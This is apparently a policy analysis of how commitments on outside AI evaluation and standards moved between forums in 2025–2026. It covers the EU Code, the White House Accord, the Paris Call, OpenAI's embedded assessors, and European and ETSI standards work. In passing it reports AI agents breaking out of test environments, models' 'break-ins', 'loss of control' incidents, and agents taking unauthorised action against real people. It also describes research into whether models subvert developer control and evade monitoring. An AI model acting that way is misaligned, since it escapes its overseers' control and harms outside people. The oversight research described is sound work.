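After a model's release, the Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, evaluators must also get access to that reasoning. They may publish their findings. The developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules.

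Anthropic and OpenAI were among the signatories, so before the autumn began they had already committed to Europe that they would undergo some independent evaluation, though neither had committed to hosting a permanent team of outsiders in its offices.

### California regulates the auditors

Two new California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern those who assess AI. Crowell & Moring described the state's new laws as creating "an AI auditor validation process". Both bills were introduced in February 2025. State Senator Jerry McNerney's original SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries those models caused. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's original AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let anyone report auditors' misconduct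 to it.

Neither bill, as introduced, required frontier developers to hire an auditor, which Illinois now requires. Both addressed a weakness in the EU Code, which leaves the developer to judge whether an evaluator is competent. But the original SB 813 would have let a developer seeking protection from lawsuits choose the least demanding certifier.

California's legislators finished passing bills for the year on 31 August, before Anthropic made its offer and before the White House published its accord. Neither the offer nor the accord can therefore have influenced either text.

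### Anthropic's offer and OpenAI's reply

Anthropic had argued for compulsory outside evaluation since June 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on policy. According to The Decoder, the company proposed requiring large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months of the rules taking effect. To stop "evaluator shopping", Anthropic wanted a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies.

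On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. He proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. They would therefore act as both auditors and evaluators. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent.

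Anthropic made this offer unasked, so it isn't a concession in the sense used here. It could still have become a floor if other negotiators had started to treat it as the minimum. The first sign was promising, as Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

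Nobody had negotiated with Altman either. The quick reply looks more like rivals matching each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later described how he thinks that works. He wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He claimed that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes customers and the media can have a similar effect.

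Amodei has an interest in this account because it is part of his justification for building frontier AI. If competition for staff and trust leads companies to raise their standards, OpenAI's evaluators should end up with access close to what Anthropic offered, not just a promise of it. OpenAI published its terms two months later.

### The White House Accord asks for an audit

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company runs internal controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

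The outsider must judge whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That is an auditor's job, even if the company gives it to an evaluator. The company's controls must cover training, but the Accord sets no minimum for what the outsider may see. It also gives the outsider no right to publish, so a bad report can stop at the board committee.

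Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The Accord that Anthropic signed therefore has none of the protection against evaluator shopping that the company had proposed in June.

Amodei later wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his own across the industry. That description is generous, because although both texts include an outsider, one who checks controls once a year would satisfy the Accord but fall far short of the September offer. Amodei also had an interest in presenting his idea as spreading.

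The Accord's structure has an older source. Banks and other large companies have long separated the staff who run controls from those who check them, with internal and external auditors reporting to a committee of the board. The EU Code's governance rules follow the same pattern, with board-level oversight, internal assurance and, where appropriate, outside assurance. The similarity between the Code and the Accord is more likely to come from both sets of drafters borrowing from ordinary corporate governance than from Brussels setting a floor for Washington.

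The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Crowell & Moring warned that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The threat of such lawsuits gives the companies a reason to keep any common terms loose and settle the details separately.

### The Paris Call ties developers to existing practice

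President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next negotiation on 9 November. In the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

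The last phrase removes most of the promise's force, because a developer can comply by continuing its existing arrangements, even if it has hardly any. Elsewhere in the declaration, all signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, backed by independent evaluation. How much this commitment adds depends on which standards each government has set or recognised.

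The declaration is firmer on shutdowns. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop models within their control, including during training and internal use, but the text doesn't set the level of risk at which a company must use them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed out that there are no shared risk limits and reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

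The documentary evidence points to precedents outside Washington. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the G7's Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid the groundwork. The passage doesn't mention the White House Accord, signed six weeks earlier. The omission may be diplomatic, since the United States took part in the discussions but didn't sign the Paris Call.

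The list of signatories varies by source. The Dutch government's copy lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's count of six governments and ten companies omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes Sakana AI. Neither list includes Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI, all of which had signed the Accord. BetaKit reported that the declaration remained open to new endorsements, so the extra governments may have joined late.

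These four companies are more likely absent because of the shutdown clause or the missing American signature than because of the clause on evaluators, which requires less than they had accepted in September. Accepting one forum's terms didn't lead them to join the next.

### OpenAI signs with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI published the terms that would test Altman's promise. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will study the company's models, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training).

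Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

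METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by being rewarded for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on a test of the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

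These are evaluators in the full sense, with access to models in training, so the agreements go well beyond the Accord. Whether they match Altman's promise is another matter. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team and chooses which staff they may speak to. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

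"Employee-like access" is a vague term. Few employees can see everything, and a company whose agents had broken out of their test environments has reason to be careful about who handles its unreleased models. METR had offered a sensible definition in October, when it wrote that outside researchers would ideally have the access of "an employee studying similar questions". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. The access falls short of what METR says it needs.

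The publication rules improve on some earlier practice. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for its open-weight model gpt-oss, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post for OpenAI's approval. OpenAI had also set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope. Under the 2026 terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions.

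The reports could still be weaker because Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, an engineer might tell an evaluator that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it can confirm it from the logs. If it can't and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

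Payment also affects independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. METR therefore has no fee to lose if it displeases a company, but it still depends on companies that can refuse access next time.

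### A promise in September, an accord in November

OpenAI's announcement contains the clearest link between two forums in these months. In the passage quoted by ITPro, the company wrote that the assessments "also support our commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence". OpenAI faced both sets of terms, and the later agreements are stricter than the Accord, as would be expected if the Accord had served as a floor.

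The link is weaker as evidence that the Accord led to the agreements. OpenAI had worked with METR and Apollo for years, and its report in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* had already named both as outside assessors. The word "also" suggests that OpenAI had other reasons for the agreements. A company can cite the Accord when describing work it would have commissioned anyway.

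Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord but not Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, and he read the omission as a possible retreat. On this reading, the Accord gave OpenAI an easier standard by which to judge itself. Its four evaluations would fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised but exceed the independent assessment of controls promised in the Accord.

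The Accord did not formally release OpenAI from the promise, and OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with further embedded work to come. Mowshowitz himself hoped the pilot would lead to the full commitment. But the episode shows how a later, weaker text can undercut an earlier promise without repealing it. The Accord is well suited to the kind of face-saving retreat that Schelling described.

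On 3 December, the six companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. CNA reported that by 31 December each would form its internal team and hire an external auditor, and they would announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They would have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

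The deadlines make the Accord firmer but no stricter about access. They also oddly require the company to have an auditor a month before it must have minimum standards to audit against. An auditor hired early could help write those standards, but it would then have to judge its own work. If an auditor must be "hired", METR's unpaid assessments may not count. OpenAI would then need another firm, even though METR has much deeper access than a typical auditor.

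### The terms compared

The table shows the terms as published or reported. A dash marks a point left open.

| Text | Who chooses and pays | What the assessor may see | May it publish? | After a bad finding | Who signed and who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, July 2025 | Developer chooses; access after release is free | The model; after release, also a version with the fewest safeguards | Yes, for evaluations after release, with a delay of up to 30 business days in normal cases | Developer must weigh it when judging whether risks are acceptable | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and xAI signed this chapter; Meta did not |
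| SB 813 and AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | Developer chooses; the state designates certifiers and enrols auditors | – | – | Under SB 813, the certifier could withdraw its certificate | Legislation, so no signatures |
| Anthropic's offer, 12 September 2026 | – | Employee-like access, including to training | Evaluators report incidents | – | Anthropic; Altman promised that OpenAI would match it |
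| White House Accord, 29 September, with the December deadlines | Each company hires its own auditor | No minimum | No right to publish | Board committee sees that the company fixes the problem | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed; Microsoft did not |
| Paris Call, 9 November | – | Whatever fits existing arrangements | Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings | No specific duty | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and others signed; Google and Meta did not |
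| OpenAI's agreements, 16 November | OpenAI chooses; METR takes no fee for risk assessments | Selected checkpoints, code, data and staff, on terms that differ by assessor | Yes, with redactions | A procedure for disputes | OpenAI with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |

### How much the summer's incidents explain

The summer's events included the attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins by Anthropic's models, and Meta's disclosure that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment. If these events caused the autumn's agreements, one would expect the texts to appear after July, focus on hacking and loss of control, and differ in their details, since each forum would be reacting to the news rather than to the others' terms.

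Amodei gave two reasons why his position had hardened, the Hugging Face attack and the use of AI to build its successors. The Accord requires controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a requirement Mascellino linked to the summer's disclosures. The Paris Call asks for faster sharing of information about serious cyber and control incidents. Almost every text sets different terms on access, publication and payment.

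The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also gave people a practical reason to want evaluators on site for longer. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI, and six in total. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than human researchers'. A team that stays for four months can at least check more of the evidence itself.

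But the idea predates the incidents. The EU Code and the two California bills date from 2025, and Anthropic proposed compulsory evaluators in June 2026. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it published guidance on such work, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), on 29 May, about six weeks before the attack. The summer's events better explain the idea's urgency in the autumn than its content.

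The summer's testing incidents could even have given developers a reason to keep outsiders away from their most capable systems. In a post on the incidents, OpenAI traced one problem to Irregular, an outside firm that was testing OpenAI's models in an environment that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic suspended external cyber tests for several weeks, but by September both companies were promising more outside access.

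Competition for trust helps to explain that choice. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it made its offer, according to The Indian Express, and Altman would have looked evasive if he had refused to match the offer. The pressure on OpenAI grew in November, when California's attorney general sued it over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. ITPro reported the lawsuit in the same week as the four agreements. OpenAI must have been negotiating with the assessors before then, so the lawsuit can't have been the original reason, though it made the announcement more useful.

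Together, the incidents and the rivalry can explain nearly all of the autumn's developments without any forum having taken another's terms as its minimum. They explain less well only why six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, accepted an outside auditor in the same words. Agreeing on that shared wording required a negotiation, which the White House provided.

### Stricter on dates, weaker on access

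The broadest proposals for access to models appeared on 12 September, in an essay and a social media post. Governments and companies agreed to less in every joint text afterwards. The Accord replaces employee-like access with an assessment of controls, and the Paris Call allows existing arrangements to continue. OpenAI's own agreements restore much of the proposed access, but only for one company and for a few months.

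OpenAI's assessors can see training data and checkpoints, which is deeper access than the EU Code guarantees after release. But the Code applies to each new model unless an exception holds, and its signatories must answer to a regulator. The Accord's advantage is that it reaches Meta, which had refused to sign the Code. Meta has now accepted a duty to bring in an outside auditor, though this duty is much lighter than the Code's and nobody enforces it.

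The offer of embedded evaluators did not become a floor in the weeks when it was most likely to. Two of the Accord's six signatories signed a text without a stricter term that they had publicly endorsed 17 days earlier. They may have tried to include it and failed, since Meta and Nvidia had made no such promise and signatories to a joint text tend to settle on what the most reluctant of them will accept. A draft of the Accord or an account of the talks would show whether anyone proposed the term.

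An audit of internal controls comes closer to being a minimum among these companies. Illinois requires one, the FRONTIER Act would require one, and the Accord now has a date for one. In a June blueprint for federal rules, OpenAI had already argued that developers' voluntary White House commitments were among the building blocks of a national framework, which makes it harder for the company to object if Congress builds on the latest set. Amodei wants Congress to require more than that, and his November essay listed auditing and embedded evaluators as separate principles for legislation.

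## ISO texts in Brussels and a British code at ETSI

Formal standards bodies have standing agreements on how one can adopt another's text, while legislatures and summits borrow from one another without a set procedure. A term should therefore pass more easily between standards bodies. But when the EU wanted standards to support its AI Act, the European drafters judged the main international standard on managing AI insufficient and wrote another alongside it. A British code on AI security became a European standard in about a year through ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, but that alone gave it no status under the Act.

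### How a text crosses from ISO to Europe

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (which covers electrical technology), have a joint AI committee called JTC 21. The Vienna Agreement links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement links IEC with CENELEC.

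According to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*, these agreements let CEN and CENELEC adopt a finished international standard, with or without amendments, or write their own standard and base parts of it on an international one. The European and international committees can also develop a single text in parallel. In autumn 2025, ISO and IEC were leading joint projects on logging events in AI systems and on evaluating systems that process language, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for people outside the committees.

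Writing as JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben said in *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025) that the committee aimed to reuse as much of SC 42's output as possible, to save time and limit divergence. Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 standards that SC 42 had published or was developing in November 2025, of which about 20 overlapped with the European programme. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from Portail Qualité, gives a total of 92 by July 2026. The two committees also share some members. An international term therefore has a good chance of reappearing in Europe, whether or not anyone conceded it.

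Vocabulary may have moved the other way, from the Commission's advisers to the standards bodies. An expert group that advised the Commission promoted the phrase "trustworthy AI" in 2019. Hennessy and Mügge see its influence in a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthiness and in a European framework standard now in draft. Its influence on the ISO/IEC report is somewhat uncertain, because SC 42 began work in 2018 and may have started drafting before the expert group finished. The phrase was easy to accept because it doesn't commit a company to any particular test.

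### What the Commission asked for

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but states them in general terms. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (how a company or an outside body checks that a system complies).

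Companies don't have to follow the resulting standards. But once the European Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a system built to it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to a draft of the Commission's amended request.

If the Commission had accepted an existing ISO text as sufficient, that text would in practice have set the upper limit on what was required. The European committee's judgement of the ISO texts therefore mattered a good deal to companies that already used them.

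### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI work. Hennessy and Mügge report that members of JTC 21 raised two objections to using it for the Act. The standard deals with operational risk to the organisation rather than the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that concern the Act. It also addresses an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products.

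Suppose a lender's credit-scoring system wrongly rejects 200 applicants a year, and few of them find out. The lender loses a little business and may face an occasional complaint, so an assessment of risks to the lender could rate the flaw as minor. An assessment of risks to people would start with the 200 applicants who should have got a loan. The lender could also have every policy and committee that a management standard requires and still use a biased system.

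Hennessy and Mügge base their account of the objections on two anonymous committee members and a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The official texts support their account. The Commission's request, as Hennessy and Mügge summarise it, treats risk management as continuous assessment throughout a system's life to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to identify and manage the same risks.

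However, ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies, and to consider the results in its own risk assessment. The Act goes further by requiring the provider to reduce the remaining risk to a level it can judge acceptable. An organisation that took the ISO assessment seriously would have done much of the work the Act requires, but following the standard doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk will be acceptable.

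The committee put the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption unchanged and wrote a separate European draft, prEN 18286, on quality management for the purposes of the Act. According to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, the ISO standard does not cover all the Act's quality-management requirements, and the European one should. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can keep it but will have to do more to gain the presumption of compliance.

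The ISO standard was a template, since Hennessy and Mügge describe the European work on quality management as building on it. It may also have been a floor, if the European drafters kept every requirement from it. It was not a ceiling, although some people outside the committee thought it should have been.

### The shortcut of October 2025

The European standards were late. The Commission first set a deadline of April 2025, but by late 2024 Hallensleben was saying the deadline was autumn 2025. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. On 30 September 2025, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC postponed registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

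Two weeks later the boards changed the drafting procedure, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts, all already active in the committee, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The larger working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. The boards also allowed JTC 21 to skip the usual Formal Vote and publish a standard straight after a successful Public Enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments and vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

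The second change affects what happens to objections. A national body might support a draft at the Enquiry but ask for a tougher robustness test. If the vote is positive and JTC 21 uses the shortcut, it publishes the draft without the tougher test and considers the comment for the next version. By then, companies will have built their compliance work around the first version and will probably resist paying to redo it. A request to loosen the draft would also have to wait.

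MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people had already voiced opposition. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the Enquiry remained open to everyone. ETUC added that JTC 21's chair had drawn up a plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

Press reports described the move as a suspension of consensus. That is reasonable for the six delayed drafts, because a small group took over their line-by-line negotiation, but it doesn't fit the whole programme. The working group on quality management had agreed its draft unanimously on 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began.

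People also disagree about how far the Commission was responsible. Hennessy and Mügge call the measures unprecedented and say the measures would amount to exceptional interference if the boards acted under Commission pressure. CEN and CENELEC say only that they consulted "institutional partners". At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen that November, the Commission welcomed the decisions, but that doesn't show it had demanded them.

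### ISO and IEC turn down two joint projects

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout*, reported that ISO and IEC's AI committee responded within two weeks by deciding not to develop two standards for the AI Act in parallel with the Europeans. The United States and others opposed giving CEN the lead.

Peter Brown argued against the Europeans in an opinion article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. He said that standards win acceptance because everyone affected can help write them, and that leaving the writing to a small, less accountable group puts that acceptance at risk. A standard written without an open process could also conflict with World Trade Organization guidelines on trade barriers. He thought the Commission should have checked which existing international standards would satisfy each legal requirement before asking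 for new European ones.

He also reported an older complaint that European national bodies vote in both the European and the international committee, while American or Japanese bodies vote only in the international one. Companies from those countries must still deal with European standards if they want to sell in Europe.

Europeans were divided over pausing joint work. According to Brown, some national experts feared that a pause would waste years of work and leave companies unable to plan. Others backed it, citing sovereignty and the need to keep the standards consistent with EU law. American stakeholders also backed it, complaining that Europe was putting its sovereignty ahead of compatible standards.

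Brown's objection to the procedure is stronger than his case for using existing texts. ISO and IEC had good reason to refuse joint authorship if one partner could hand the drafting to a few selected experts. But the existing management standard did not cover all of the Act's requirements, so relying on it would have meant either amending it or accepting less than the law requires.

Cooperation continued after the refusal. In December 2025, ETUC still listed joint projects under ISO and IEC leadership on logging, language processing and a taxonomy of AI methods. For the two abandoned projects, though, a term agreed in Europe no longer passes to ISO through a shared text, so someone would have to propose it there and win agreement again.

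### Where the European standards stand

JTC 21 discussed a new timetable at its Copenhagen meeting in November 2025. The table shows how far the main texts had progressed by December.

| Subject | Who is writing it | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001) | ISO and IEC; Europe proposes to adopt it as it stands | Public Enquiry until 12 February 2026 |
| Quality management under the Act (prEN 18286) | JTC 21 | Public Enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
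| Logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | Joint project led by ISO and IEC | Consultation until 10 February 2026 |
| Transparency, logging and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | JTC 21 | Enquiry expected on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | JTC 21 | Enquiry expected on 11 February 2026 |
| Risk management | JTC 21 | Drafters working through more than 400 requests for reconsideration |
| Cybersecurity | JTC 21 | Redrafting after a Commission review |
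| Datasets; bias | JTC 21 | Working drafts expected around the end of 2025 |

The cybersecurity draft is the best example of an outside authority enforcing a minimum. The Commission reviewed it before the Public Enquiry and listed the improvements it would need to qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafting team then began a full rewrite. Outside consultants normally do these assessments, but for the AI Act the Commission is doing them itself and has decided to check every requested standard before the Enquiry. The minimum in these checks comes from the Act, so the Commission does not need to show that companies have accepted a term elsewhere.

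In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems until standards and other support were ready. The amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the standards available in late 2026, which is now at least a year before companies need them. A finished standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission has approved and cited it.

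### Who drafts, and who gives way

Gornet (2025) drew on interviews with JTC 21 experts for a doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, and found that experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part. Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, described a similar imbalance, saying that full-time standards experts know the procedures better and so find it easier to advance their employers' agendas.

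The subject was also unfamiliar to the technical specialists, who had to turn fundamental rights into requirements while under pressure to deliver good standards on time. Gornet argues that standards bodies avoid such hard choices by keeping their texts general, and that the main framework standard may largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. For instance, a clause might require a company to manage unwanted bias without setting a maximum gap in error rates between two groups. A company that accepts such a clause concedes little, so the next forum gains little by copying it.

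A Commission policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that knowledge and good arguments, not political pressure, win in these committees. The Commission has no vote there, but a paper from the Council of the EU describes the Commission's AI Office as an active participant that continuously assesses whether drafts meet the request. Two standard-setters said officials had objected to drafts that departed from the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this with caution because they had few sources and could not check it against the committee's records.

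None of these accounts names a company that gave up a particular term. JTC 21's drafts are confidential, and a published standard doesn't list the objections its drafters overcame. Similar clauses in an ISO text and a European one could reflect a hard-won concession, a shared author or pressure to meet a deadline. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's oversight of the process in 2025. In a 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she credited the Commission with clarifying how it monitors the work and what its officials do in JTC 21.

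Confidentiality also makes a company less likely to become known for a concession, because outsiders see only the finished standard. Committee members see more, and some sit on both committees, so they could still tell others that a company had conceded.

Frontier developers had little at stake in these drafts. The Commission's 2023 request didn't mention generative AI because the draft Act didn't yet cover it. In late 2024, JTC 21 still had no project on the specific problems of generative AI, and the EU was dealing with general-purpose models through its Code of Practice instead. Hallensleben added that OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Meta were too focused on competition to make standards work a priority for their generative AI engineers.

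Large technology companies sit on JTC 21, and civil society groups complain that these companies have too much influence there. But the committee mostly negotiates rules for AI systems in general, such as how to document a hiring tool's training data. What a company accepts in those rules is weak evidence of whether it would agree to pause a dangerous model or admit outside testers.

### Britain takes its code to ETSI

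The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025 and planned from the start to use it as the basis for an international standard at ETSI. Companies, universities and public bodies can join ETSI directly, so the government could bring its own text. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223, in April 2025. A European standard, EN 304 223, followed around the end of the year. All three texts have 13 principles and cover an AI system from design to disposal.

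Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, so a change from "should" to "shall" would suggest tightening. The British code already followed this convention. It says that an organisation's security training "shall" cover AI, and that a developer "shall" assess the security risks when deciding whether to create a system. ETSI's specification keeps both as requirements, so the move to ETSI made the text no stricter on these two points. Even "shall" binds only a company that claims to follow the text or has promised a customer that it will.

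The text's standing changed because national standards bodies vote on a European standard, publish it as their own and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. A Spanish hospital buying an AI system can now ask for compliance with a standard published by its own national body, whereas before it could cite only a foreign government's advice.

ETSI clearly used the code as its template. It is harder to call the code a floor, in the sense of a concession that bound the party that made it, because a government wrote the code and then promoted it at ETSI. The transfer shows that a determined author can take its text from one forum to another. Showing that a developer made a concession would require a consultation response or an ETSI draft in which a company tried and failed to change a "shall" to a "should".

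Britain had used this route before. Its 2018 code on the security of internet-connected consumer devices also had 13 guidelines, and it became an ETSI specification in 2019 and a European standard in 2020. In 2024, three of its requirements became law in Britain. Manufacturers must not use universal default passwords, must give the public a way to report security flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. The government chose the requirements it thought most urgent and left the others voluntary, so only part of the code became a legal minimum even though the code had become a European standard.

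For AI, a similar step in the EU would need the Commission's cooperation. Following an ETSI standard creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the Commission cites that standard. Hennessy and Mügge counted 56 ETSI standards on AI, published or in development, in November 2025 and knew of none that was due to become a harmonised standard under the Commission's request. The Commission had given the leading role to CEN and CENELEC, after complaining in 2022 that some multinationals held too many votes in ETSI. ETSI has since reserved decisions on harmonised standards for national bodies. JTC 21 has been writing its own cybersecurity standard for the Act, so a company that meets ETSI's 13 principles may still have to satisfy a separate European text on much the same subject.

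### Best practice that could become a standard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is now trying something similar with frontier developers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices and controls AISI considers most urgent and how it wants to develop them with industry. The plan follows the prime minister's commitment at the UN in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI expects that the resulting practices "could later inform formal technical standards".

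The institute also says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Developers can therefore help write the practices without accepting any of them as a legal duty, which should suit those that expect tougher demands later.

The plan calls for new practices, so at least some of it should go beyond what companies already do. But a developer that adopts one of them may be responding to recent events rather than to the plan. AISI says that risks are now emerging earlier, during development, and every government and company had already seen this in the summer's attacks by AI agents. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

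SC 42 is already working on two documents that could include such practices, a framework for reporting AI incidents and a specification for red-teaming. Frontier developers have made promises to governments on both subjects. The committees' own drafts are unlikely to show whether the practices that reach SC 42 began as concessions, but later readers could tell if AISI kept a public record of what each developer proposed and opposed.

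## Patent terms, encryption and trade treaties

JTC 21's drafts are confidential, so it is hard to tell who conceded to whom. Three older cases are better documented. A patent dispute at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) produced public votes and letters, two standards bodies argued about encryption in public letters, and researchers have compared the texts of several hundred trade agreements.

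### What patent owners promise the IEEE

The IEEE, a professional association, publishes the standards behind Wi-Fi, many of which rely on patented inventions. A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. Before the IEEE settles on a design, several technologies may compete for inclusion. Afterwards, manufacturers build products around the chosen technology, and its owner can charge them more than the invention alone would justify because switching would be expensive, a problem economists call hold-up.

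To limit hold-up, the IEEE asks patent owners for a letter of assurance. An owner can promise to license its patents free of charge, to license them at reasonable rates without unfair discrimination, or not to enforce them. It can also send a negative letter, declining to promise any of these. It may also ignore the request, but the IEEE takes the missing letter into account when deciding whether to approve the standard.

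The word "reasonable" had no agreed meaning. In one lawsuit over 19 patents, the owner proposed $16.17 per tablet computer and the court awarded less than ten cents. In 2007 the IEEE invited patent owners to state their maximum rates in their letters, but only two of the next 40 or so letters did.

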